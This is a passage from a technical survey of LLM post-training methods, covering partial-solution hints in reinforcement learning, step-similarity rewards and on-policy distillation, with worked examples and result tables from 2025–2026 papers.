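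*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical approach based on MaxRL, a form of reinforcement learning. For right-or-wrong rewards, MaxRL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct attempts. If a fraction p of the attempts at a problem succeed, each correct one gets a weight of 1/p and each wrong one gets zero, so every solvable problem has about the same total weight, however rarely the model solves it. Because the loss has the same form as in SFT and pretraining, a single training run can combine ordinary text, demonstrations and fresh attempts in any proportion, and the developer mainly has to decide what to mix and when.

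They tested this on a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch, using logic puzzles with computer-generated solutions. The best mixed schedules beat the best staged ones on final accuracy, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Staged training gave higher accuracy at intermediate budgets, and also on the basic puzzles before reinforcement learning began, so a model's score at that point was a poor guide to how much it would learn later.

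In a second experiment, Song, Zhang and colleagues came closer to the test that Limozin and colleagues did not run, because the 760-million-parameter model had already trained on mathematics, code and reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. They then mixed between 0 and 5% of similar material into reinforcement learning on mathematics. As the share rose, accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same or fell very slightly, but the largest shares gave the best chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. Mixing also preserved more of what the model had learned earlier, although its accuracy in programming fell. When they then trained the models on programming with reinforcement learning alone, all the mixed models overtook the model trained without mixing in accuracy, and the model with the 5% share did best.

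## Using part of a solution on problems the model never solves

When every rollout on a problem fails, GRPO has no success to reinforce. SFT on a worked solution provides one, but the model can learn to reproduce the solution's wording without learning to find the steps itself. Several methods therefore reveal only part of the solution, or only its general plan, and leave the rest to the model. The model then succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work, but the new skill is useful only if the model can still apply it without the help.

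### Moving the starting point back

Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a program can check it. The policy succeeds 0% of the time from the start, but 40% of the time when given the first six steps. If all ten steps were equally hard, a 40% chance of completing the last four would imply about an 80% chance per step, and about a 10% chance of completing all ten. A rate near zero therefore suggests that at least one early step is much harder than the others. Say it is step three, which introduces an unusual idea.

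The table shows how training might go with groups of eight. The rates after the first two rows are invented.

| Policy starts at | Success rate | Typical group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0% | 0 correct, 8 wrong | – | 0 |
| Step 7 | 40% | 3 correct, 5 wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Step 7, after practice | 95% | 8 correct | 0 | – |
| Step 5 | 50% | 4 correct, 4 wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 |
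| Step 3 | 15% | 1 correct, 7 wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Step 1, after practice | 25% | 2 correct, 6 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 |

As the policy practises from step seven, it gets better at the ending until every attempt succeeds. All attempts in the group then earn the same reward, which again gives no training signal, so the starting point must move back. From step five, the policy has to write only two unfamiliar steps before it reaches the part it has practised. Once it sometimes succeeds from step one, ordinary GRPO can train it without the partial solution.

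The process can also stall. If the policy never produces the idea in step three, all eight attempts starting there fail, while all eight starting from step four may succeed. In that case, no starting point gives a group with both successes and failures, and practicing the later steps does not teach the policy step three.

### How much to reveal

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a suitable starting point on each problem. The policy first makes eight attempts without help. If any succeed, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all fail, the method divides an expert solution into ten parts and reveals the first half. It then reveals more if all eight new attempts fail and less if all succeed, and stops when some succeed and others fail. The search adapts to the policy's current ability, but each round requires another group of rollouts.

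UFT, a method from Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, follows a schedule instead. It reveals a random number of sentences, at most five. The expected share falls along a cosine curve from 95% to 5% over the first 300 training steps, and the last 200 steps use no hints. UFT also trains the policy to imitate the revealed text:

objective = GRPO objective on the policy's continuation + β Σ log π(revealed tokens)

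The weight β is 0.001. With the whole solution revealed, the formula reduces to SFT, and with nothing revealed it reduces to reinforcement learning.

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Prefix-RFT, which gives a hint to only one rollout in eight. The hint's length is random, between a minimum and 95% of the solution, and the minimum falls from 95% to 5% during training. All eight rollouts form one group. If only the hinted rollout succeeds, it gets an advantage of +0.875 and the others get −0.125. Prefix-RFT uses Dr. GRPO, so it does not divide by the standard deviation. The hint's tokens also get +0.875, so the policy learns the opening it was given as well as the ending it wrote. As the unaided attempts improve, the hinted rollout's advantage shrinks, and so does the demonstration's influence.

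Of the revealed tokens, Prefix-RFT trains only on the 20% where the policy's predictions have the highest entropy. The policy has little to learn from expert tokens it already predicts confidently, and expert tokens that contradict a confident prediction would cause disruptively large updates.

### Whether to train on the revealed steps

A hint can help by starting the policy at a point from which it can solve the problem, and by giving it text to imitate. Huang and colleagues separated these two effects in experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests, all without hints.

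| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| One hinted rollout in eight, no training on the hint | 45.4 |
| One hinted rollout in eight, training on all of the hint | 45.7 |
| Prefix-RFT: training on the most uncertain fifth of the hint | 51.8 |
| All eight rollouts hinted, no training on the hint | 33.8 |

The whole gain came from training on the right tokens, and starting one attempt from part of a solution added nothing by itself. Huang and colleagues also list 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but that figure uses the faulty SFT baseline that Limozin and colleagues corrected. The rows of the table share a training set-up, so they can still be compared with one another.

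Liu and colleagues also found that the imitation term mattered. Without it, their hint schedule did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on small models, and worse than SFT alone on Llama-3.2-1B. The full method, UFT, averaged 9.5% over nine tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 3.3% for reinforcement learning alone and 7.3% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than UFT on Qwen2.5-3B, at 32.2% to 30.9%, and the two-stage sequence beat UFT on Llama-3.2-3B, at 4.8% to 3.7%. The SFT baselines used short human-written solutions, so they provide little evidence about SFT on long reasoning.

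BREAD, which trains only on the policy's continuation, is evidence on the other side. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on NuminaMath-CoT problems, it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for GRPO and 53.7% for SFT followed by GRPO. It needed expert solutions for only 36.7% of the problems. The gain varied with problem difficulty and the model. On the easier MATH problems, SFT followed by GRPO was about level with BREAD (84.6% to 84.3%). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath-CoT, BREAD beat GRPO by only 1.4 points.

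The results most likely disagree because the two methods use hints differently. BREAD gives hints only on problems that the policy fails, and chooses a hint length that produces both successes and failures. The other method includes one rollout with a hint of random length in every group, which helps exploration much less. The two papers also used different models and data, and neither tested the other's method.

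The theory supports the exploration argument, but only within narrow limits. If each step succeeds with probability ε, the chance of completing all ten steps of a solution is ε¹⁰, while the chance of completing the last four when given the first six is ε⁴. At ε = 0.5, these are about 0.1% and 6%. Liu and colleagues prove a stronger result for a solution with H steps and B options at each. In the worst case, reinforcement learning must try at least Bᴴ/4 complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate, while the number required by a version of UFT grows only polynomially with H.

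The constants in that guarantee are large. For ten steps, ten options and a policy that starts by choosing at random, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ attempts, which is more than the 2.5 × 10⁹ in the lower bound for reinforcement learning. At twenty steps the formula gives the smaller number, 7 × 10¹² against 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The proof also treats every partial solution as a separate entry in a table, so it covers finding the answer to one problem but not transfer to others.

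### Rewarding similarity to the expert's next step

A policy can learn from a hard step without ever completing the solution if something scores the step itself. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, do this by comparing it with the expert's. They cut a solution into its numbered steps and make a separate exercise of each one except the last, so the ten-step proof would yield nine. In each exercise the policy sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks in a marked-off passage, and then writes the next step. The reward is

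2M / T

where M counts the characters in matching stretches of the two steps and T is their combined length. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The thinking has no effect on the reward, so the policy can reason in its own way. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same step, and the method drops groups in which the rewards are nearly equal. This signal is cheap, because it requires no process reward model to judge the steps.

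The similarity reward can also favour the wrong step. In the algebra problem, the expert follows 3x − 15 = 6 with "3x = 21". The mistaken "3x = −9" shares five characters with the expert's step and scores 10/14, or 0.71. The valid alternative "x − 5 = 2", which divides both sides by 3, also matches five characters but is longer, so it scores 10/16, or 0.63. In a group containing only these two attempts, GRPO would reinforce the mistake. Longer steps provide more text to compare, but the reward still measures wording. In training curves, this failure would appear as a rising similarity reward while the share of correct final answers stays flat or falls.

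Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and averaged seven scores from four mathematics tests:

| Training | Reported average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| R³, which starts the policy partway through solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity reward on the whole solution | 25.9 |
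| Similarity reward on each step | 27.6 |
| Step similarity, then final-answer reinforcement learning | 28.3 |

The reported 27.6 doesn't match the individual scores for that method, which average 26.9. If those scores are right, its lead over R³ is 0.3 points. Some of the scores come from a single attempt at each of 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On the three tests with 32 attempts per problem, step similarity beat final-answer rewards on AIME 2024, 13.2 to 11.1, and was slightly behind on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. SFT made the model much worse in this experiment, so the results don't show how the method compares with SFT that improves the model.

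Following the similarity exercises with final-answer reinforcement learning makes sense however much the exercises help, because the second stage rewards any route that reaches the right answer. It also makes the policy solve each problem from the beginning. In the similarity exercises, the policy always continues from the expert's steps, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

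The gains on software repair were larger. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs into 134,000 exercises, and scored only the command the policy issued. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, fixed 14.8% of the bugs in the test set SWE-Bench Verified when told which files to edit. SWE-Gym-7B, another group's SFT model with the same base, fixed 8.4%. The two models learned from different sessions, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone.

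### Giving a strategy, then training without it

Giving the policy the opening of an expert's solution commits it to the expert's particular steps. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead reveals a short description of the approach, covering the type of problem, the technique and the general procedure, but no calculations or answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes five candidate descriptions from its own solution, and the best is chosen using a scoring prompt.

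Their method, Strategy-Guided Policy Optimization (SGPO), makes twelve attempts at each problem, eight without the description and four with it. GRPO trains on the eight. From the correct attempts among the four, SGPO picks the one that the policy would have been most likely to write unaided. It then goes through that text token by token and pulls the policy's predictions without the description towards its predictions with it:

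loss = GRPO loss + α × average KL(with description ‖ without description)

This is a form of self-distillation, since the same model serves as teacher and student. The method skips tokens at which the divergence exceeds 1. The weight α depends on how much the description helps:

α = 0.5 × (p_guided − p_alone + 0.1) / (p_alone + 0.1), limited to the range 0 to 0.8

p_guided and p_alone are the success rates with and without the description. In one of the paper's examples, an equation with fractional coefficients, no unaided attempt succeeded and two of the four guided ones did. The formula gives 3.0, so α takes its maximum of 0.8. If both rates were 50%, α would be 0.08. The divergence in that example was largest at steps such as choosing the common denominator, and small where the text was routine. If all four guided attempts fail, the second term disappears, leaving only the GRPO loss on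 the eight unaided attempts. The model still learns from the problem unless those eight attempts all get the same reward.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,500 problems from the DeepSeek-R1 collection, reserving about a third for an initial round of SFT. Averaged over four mathematics tests, SGPO scored 52.1%, compared with 49.9% for SFT followed by GRPO and 48.8% for LUFFY, which places whole demonstrations in the rollout group. The methods used the same SFT stage and sampling budget, and all training ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug cannot explain the difference. However, the initial SFT raised the average only from 42.2% to 42.7%, and the descriptions might help less after a stronger first stage.

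Training the policy directly on the successful guided solutions, in place of the KL term, gave 49.3%, slightly less than leaving out the descriptions. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gain comes from the change in predictions and not from a few extra correct solutions to copy. However, the method depends on limiting which attempts and tokens it learns from. Without those limits, the average fell to 45.3%.

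### When the hint is gone

Training reward is a poor measure of what a model can solve unaided when its attempts start from hints. In Prefix-RFT, the 7-billion-parameter model's hinted attempts earned nearly full reward within 100 steps, long before its unaided attempts did. A long hint may contain the answer, in which case the reward shows only that the model can copy it. Developers therefore need to plot reward separately for hinted and unaided attempts.

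A policy that relies on hints gets worse at solving problems without them, even as its hinted attempts improve. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a hint on every attempt scored 33.8% on unaided tests, almost 12 points below plain reinforcement learning. The schedule of hint lengths also matters. When they drew lengths from the same wide range throughout training, the gap between hinted and overall reward widened over time. When the minimum length fell during training, the gap narrowed and test scores were higher.

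Liu and colleagues also found that shortening hints in fixed stages made training unstable, because each cut abruptly changed the task. They say that R³, which uses hints of every length until the end of training, collapses at test time, but their scores show a milder problem. On Qwen2.5-3B, R³ reached 28.0%, below reinforcement learning alone but far above the untrained model's 17.1%, and on Llama-3.2-3B it beat UFT.

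The usual safeguard is to include unaided attempts throughout training. *POPE* (2026) trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of hard problems. It makes each hint just long enough for the base model to succeed once, and never trains on the hint itself. It reports that models gradually learned to solve the unhinted versions, which standard reinforcement learning had not taught them to do.

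A model can learn to complete partial solutions without learning to solve the same problems from the start. Its accuracy with hints then rises while its accuracy without them stays flat. For example, it might finish a proof 95% of the time from step seven but never find step three on its own. Testing the same problems with progressively shorter hints, down to none, shows how much of the solution the model still needs.

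Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on 200 problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After reinforcement learning with 40% of each solution revealed, the model's accuracy also rose without hints. In BREAD's training runs, the share of problems that the model failed in all eight unaided attempts fell steadily, so some of the skill learned from partial solutions carried over to solving problems from the start.

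Zhang and colleagues also collected 500 problems that an SFT model had failed in all three attempts, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. BREAD improved on the test problems, while GRPO, SFT and the two in sequence gained little or nothing. The model could probably already solve some of the 500 occasionally, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time. They also acknowledge that a small model may be unable to follow the expert's argument at all, in which case even a nearly complete solution doesn't help.

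## Having a teacher score the student's own attempts

A policy trained only on worked solutions first encounters its own mistakes when people use it. On-policy distillation exposes it to them during training. The student, which is the policy in training, attempts a problem, and a more capable model, the teacher, scores every token of the attempt. This feedback is as dense as a demonstration's, but it applies to text the student wrote. Several major developers now use the method, though studies from 2026 have also found that some strong teachers failed to improve their students or made them worse.

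### How small errors compound

Researchers first worked out the cost of such mistakes in robotics and games, where a student learns to copy an expert's action in each situation. After one wrong action the student may be in a situation the expert never met, with no example to follow, and is then more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the student departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Then

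student's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the later steps that a single error can spoil.

Some tasks really are this unforgiving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the formula for one, in which the expected number of mistakes is

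T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

The task behaves like copying a yes-or-no value from one's own previous output. A slip reverses the value, and every later output stays wrong until another slip reverses it back. With ε = 0.001 the numbers are:

| Length T | Mistakes if errors did not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in the copying task | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

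A sequence ten times as long contains sixty times as many mistakes.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a student on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

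After enough rounds, the student's extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, so it grows with T rather than T². Here ε is the error rate of the best available student in the situations that students reached during training, which may be higher than the error rate in the expert's situations. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at the next step, u is 1, and an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps adds about one mistake instead of 284. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have.

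Training on states that earlier students reached can also mislead. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a case in which a reckless policy often visits a state that a near-optimal policy handles badly. These visits count heavily against the near-optimal policy, even though it would seldom reach that state itself.

### Scoring four tokens

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the expert's chosen action. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025, gives a simple recipe:

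1. The student writes an attempt, and the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and returns the probability it would have given each of the same tokens. This takes a single pass, because the teacher doesn't write anything.
3. Each token gets the advantage log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A reinforcement learning update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

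In the faulty algebra attempt, the student correctly reaches 3x − 15 = 6, then writes 3x = −9 and concludes that x = −3. Here "3x", "=", "−9" and "−3" each count as one token. The advantages below are calculated from invented probabilities and shown alongside the −0.58 that GRPO gave every token in this attempt when two of eight attempts succeeded.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage in distillation | Advantage in GRPO |
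|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3x" | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 | −0.58 |
| "=" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| "−9" | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 | −0.58 |
| "−3" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.58 |

Nearly all the penalty goes to the token where the mistake occurs. The wrong final answer isn't penalised, because x = −3 follows from 3x = −9. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a real attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

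The score for a single token is a noisy measure of how the student differs from the teacher. Suppose that "−9" and "21" are the only options at the third token, and that the student gives each a probability of 0.5. It writes "−9" in half its attempts, scoring −3.22, and "21" in the other half, scoring log(0.98/0.50) = +0.67. The average is −1.27, which is the negative of the reverse KL at that token. Updating on sampled tokens therefore reduces the reverse KL on average, but the updates vary a lot between attempts.

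Computing the divergence over every possible token would remove that variation, but the Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. A common compromise uses only the student's k most probable tokens, which introduces a bias. Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, compared methods on seven mathematics tests, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Using sampled tokens and using the top 16 tokens both gave an average score of 40.7%. The average was 45.1% when they used the top 16 and removed the bias by adding the sampled token whenever it fell outside them.

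The recipe also scores each token only by its own advantage, ignoring what happens later. A stricter version would credit each token with all the advantages that follow it. The sound opening "3x" would then get −2.88, counting only the four tokens above, because a mistake came later. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the worst-case bound on the variance of the update grows with T⁴ in the strict version and only with T² in the simple one. The simple version's lower variance comes with a bias, because it doesn't penalize a token that reads well but leads the student to a later mistake.

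### From two 2023 methods to general use

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from DAgger through a 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues, which first applied the idea to models that write token by token. Two methods from 2023 gave it its present form. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL on the student's own text and credits each token with the advantages that follow it. GKD (generalized knowledge distillation), by Agarwal and colleagues, treats each position separately. It also lets the developer choose the direction of the divergence and mix the student's text with text from elsewhere.

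The method came into wide use in 2025 with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 followed, and DeepSeek-V4 uses it to merge specialist models into one. By July 2026, an open training framework also supported it, either alone or combined with GRPO rewards (LMSYS, *OPD Support in Miles*, 2026). The teacher can be the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt.

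### What the Thinking Machines experiments cost

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions that another model, QwQ-32B, wrote for 400,000 prompts. This raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each.

For comparison, Thinking Machines Lab estimated, by extrapolating from smaller amounts of data, that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The table gives computation in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The SFT figures seem to cover only the additional 1.6 million prompts, since they are four times the computation for the first 400,000.

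| Stage | Teacher | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT stage, to 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| More SFT, to about 70% (estimated) | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| On-policy distillation, to 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.66 |

Distillation takes about a ninth as much computation as further SFT if the solutions for SFT are already published, and about a thirtieth if a teacher has to write them first. But both routes begin with the same SFT stage, which took over seven times as much computation as the distillation. Including that stage, the totals are 14 for distillation and 61 for further SFT, a factor of 4.4.

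Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. On GPQA-Diamond, distillation scored 63.3% and reinforcement learning scored 61.3%.

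These figures exclude the hours spent training the teacher. If a developer has to create one with a reinforcement learning run of 17,920 hours, one student takes 19,720 hours in all, more than reinforcement learning on the student directly. Ten students from the same teacher take 35,920 hours, a fifth of what ten separate runs would take. The tenfold saving therefore applies to a developer who already has a good teacher or wants many students, but the method still depends on the long reinforcement learning run that produced the teacher.

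The teacher in the Thinking Machines experiment shows this dependence. It was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the student's base model, which worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B, although the computation figures assume the larger model. The experiment recovered much of an existing model's ability with little computation, under conditions that later research suggests were unusually favourable.

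On-policy distillation still beats SFT when the teacher is a separate and much larger model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B into two smaller Qwen3 models and averaged their scores on four competition mathematics tests. The 4-billion-parameter student rose from 15.4% to 42.6% with on-policy distillation and to 35.1% with SFT. The 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 8.8% to 23.1% with on-policy distillation and to 13.5% with SFT.

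### Why a stronger teacher can fail

A teacher's test score is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The teachers were JustRL-1.5B, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to that same student, and R1-Distill-7B, a larger sibling of the student that scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy when it learned from JustRL-1.5B, but didn't improve at all when it learned from R1-Distill-7B.

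Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. Distillation from R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it had been before reinforcement learning, removed almost exactly the improvement from reinforcement learning. Distillation from R1-Distill-7B had nearly the same effect, although that teacher scored higher than the student. The most natural explanation is that the two teachers learned from the same solutions and so assign high probability to much the same next tokens on the student's text. The larger teacher solves more problems, but its token probabilities would then give the student little information that the smaller teacher's don't.

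In both set-ups, correct attempts still tended to get higher average scores than incorrect ones, and the failing teacher's scores separated the two slightly better (0.75 against 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues suspect that its token-level corrections conflicted and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this. Hong and colleagues studied the same problem with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They show that the size of an update depends on how strongly teacher and student disagree, how easily the student's parameters can move in the directions the corrections require, and how well the corrections agree with one another. The successful teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning, and their largest corrections came at the starts of sentences and at words that steer the reasoning, while the larger, unsuccessful teachers had more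 of theirs in the middle of sentences, at digits and technical content.

A gap in style causes a separate problem, because distillation has little effect on tokens the student rarely writes. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan et al., 2026) shows that the push on a token is proportional to the student's probability for it. In the earlier choice between "−9" and "21", the teacher gives "21" a probability of 0.98. If the student gives "21" a probability of 0.5, the push on its raw score is 0.97. If the student gives it 0.001, the push is only 0.011, ninety times weaker, although this is where the correction matters most. SFT on a solution containing "21" would push with a strength of 0.5 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

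*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) shows a related limit on synthetic tasks. Four models learned to carry out a new procedure with over 95% accuracy, but when the answers depended on facts that the student didn't know, accuracy stayed at or below about 30%. The student could not tell the right digits from other plausible ones, so it rarely wrote the right ones and could rarely be rewarded for them.

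These results support training the student on the teacher's solutions first. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions written by Qwen3-4B, then distilled on-policy. This student stayed ahead of one that went straight to distillation throughout training. Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can make an unprepared student's writing degenerate. They also found that such preparation can help even if it barely raises accuracy by itself, so a developer who judges it by test scores alone might stop it too early.

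### Scores on text the teacher would never write

DAgger assumes an expert that can provide the right action in any state the student reaches. A language model acting as the teacher isn't guaranteed to do this, and its judgements can become less useful as the student's text gets further from what the teacher would have written.

Fu and colleagues found that their student sometimes fell into a loop, repeating the same text. The teacher was unlikely to start such a loop itself, but it gave the repeated tokens high probability because text that has repeated several times will probably do so again. Those probabilities are sensible as predictions but useless as a score for reasoning. This is an important exception to Thinking Machines Lab's description of reverse KL as "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour the teacher finds probable.

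In the same experiments, most tokens received negative advantages, so the few tokens with positive advantages, often fillers, had a large influence. Advantages can be extreme because each is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is about −13. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that, because of such extreme values, two nearly identical distributions of attempts can produce reverse-KL updates that differ by any amount.

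Some of the trouble comes from differences in how the two models split text into tokens. Fu and colleagues distilled OpenThinker3-7B, which averages 56.0% on five mathematics tests, into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averages 28.2%. Ordinary sampled-token distillation raised the student's average to 36.4%. The models tokenized certain special markers differently, so the teacher penalized the student for text that meant the same thing. Ignoring those tokens raised the average to 40.7%. The paper's main proposal, comparing the models over the teacher's most probable tokens, gave 41.7%, so fixing the token mismatch was enough to get most of the improvement. The 19.8% gain reported in the abstract is the relative increase from 34.8% to 41.7% in a separate experiment that mixed mathematics with household tasks in a text game.

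The teacher's scores become less reliable as the student's attempts get longer. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum length of the attempts, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training collapsed late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of its attempts, then progressively earlier. In another test, they cut off long attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuation was more accurate than the student's own by 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 0.02. Part of this decline would occur with any teacher, since the answer may be largely settled after 16,000 tokens. Whatever the cause, the student can learn little from the teacher at points where the teacher can't improve the outcome.

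Even on shorter text, much of the teacher's disagreement with the student is unrelated to getting the right answer. Armandpour and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on reading comprehension and general knowledge questions. They used tens of thousands of additional attempts per question to estimate the student's chance of success after each possible next token. From these estimates, they computed the change that would most improve the student's success and compared its direction with that of the distillation update, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The averages were 0.028 to 0.058 on incorrect attempts and 0.001 to 0.012 on correct ones.

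These values are very low. Many disagreements were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". Training may still work, because small alignments can add up over many tokens while the unrelated parts average out. But the low values suggest that a correct attempt gains little from the teacher's corrections. No teacher was best on every task. On the reading questions, larger models gave Qwen3-1.7B better guidance than it could give itself from a worked solution, but this wasn't true on the general knowledge questions.

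### Variety and the teacher's ceiling

Reverse KL tends to concentrate a student's probabilities, so distillation can make its attempts less varied. Li and colleagues saw this most clearly when the student trained on problems from the teacher's own reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose but entropy fell substantially, so they recommend mixing in other problems. The loss isn't inevitable. After Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with SFT on the teacher's solutions, on-policy distillation increased the share of AIME problems the models solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This would be unlikely if the models had lost most of their alternative approaches.

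The teacher's ability sets a more basic limit. Reverse KL is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training that fully minimizes it produces a copy of the teacher. Small students usually remain well below the teacher's level. Meng and colleagues' teacher averaged 47.7%, while their best students with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters averaged 45.1% and 28.9%, respectively. Yang, Liu and colleagues' teacher scored 59.7%, about 17 points above the better of its two students.

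A student that already outperforms its teacher can get worse when it is trained to match that teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distilled JustRL-1.5B, which scores 51.3% on AIME 2024, into R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7% before the distillation. The student's score fell to about 50%.

### Getting past the teacher

Reward extrapolation, the proposal of Yang, Liu and colleagues, continues past the teacher in the direction the teacher has already moved. It needs a reference model, usually the student before distillation, and aims for these probabilities:

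log π_target = log π_teacher + (λ − 1)(log π_teacher − log π_reference) + constant

With λ = 1, this is ordinary distillation. Suppose the reference gives the better of two tokens a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.80. The target probability is then 0.85 with λ = 1.25 and 0.89 with λ = 1.5.

The student trained with this method outperformed its teacher when both were the same size. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the student started as the same model before that training.

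| Model | Average on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 |
| Reward extrapolation, λ = 1.25, 50 steps | 48.0 |

The two-point lead is modest, and Yang, Liu and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after comparing several values on the same tests. They kept that value in later experiments, where it still beat ordinary distillation. At λ = 1.5 training could become unstable, probably because the student began to optimize for tokens on which the teacher and reference differed for reasons unrelated to correctness. The student's answers also grew longer. Extrapolation added two to three points for students smaller than the teacher, but they still scored far below it, at 45.3% and 25.4% against the teacher's 59.7%.

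Feng and colleagues use the same difference between two models to let a weak teacher improve a stronger student. They compare the teacher after reinforcement learning with the same model before it, and reward the student for tokens that became more probable:

reward for a token = log π_teacher after − log π_teacher before

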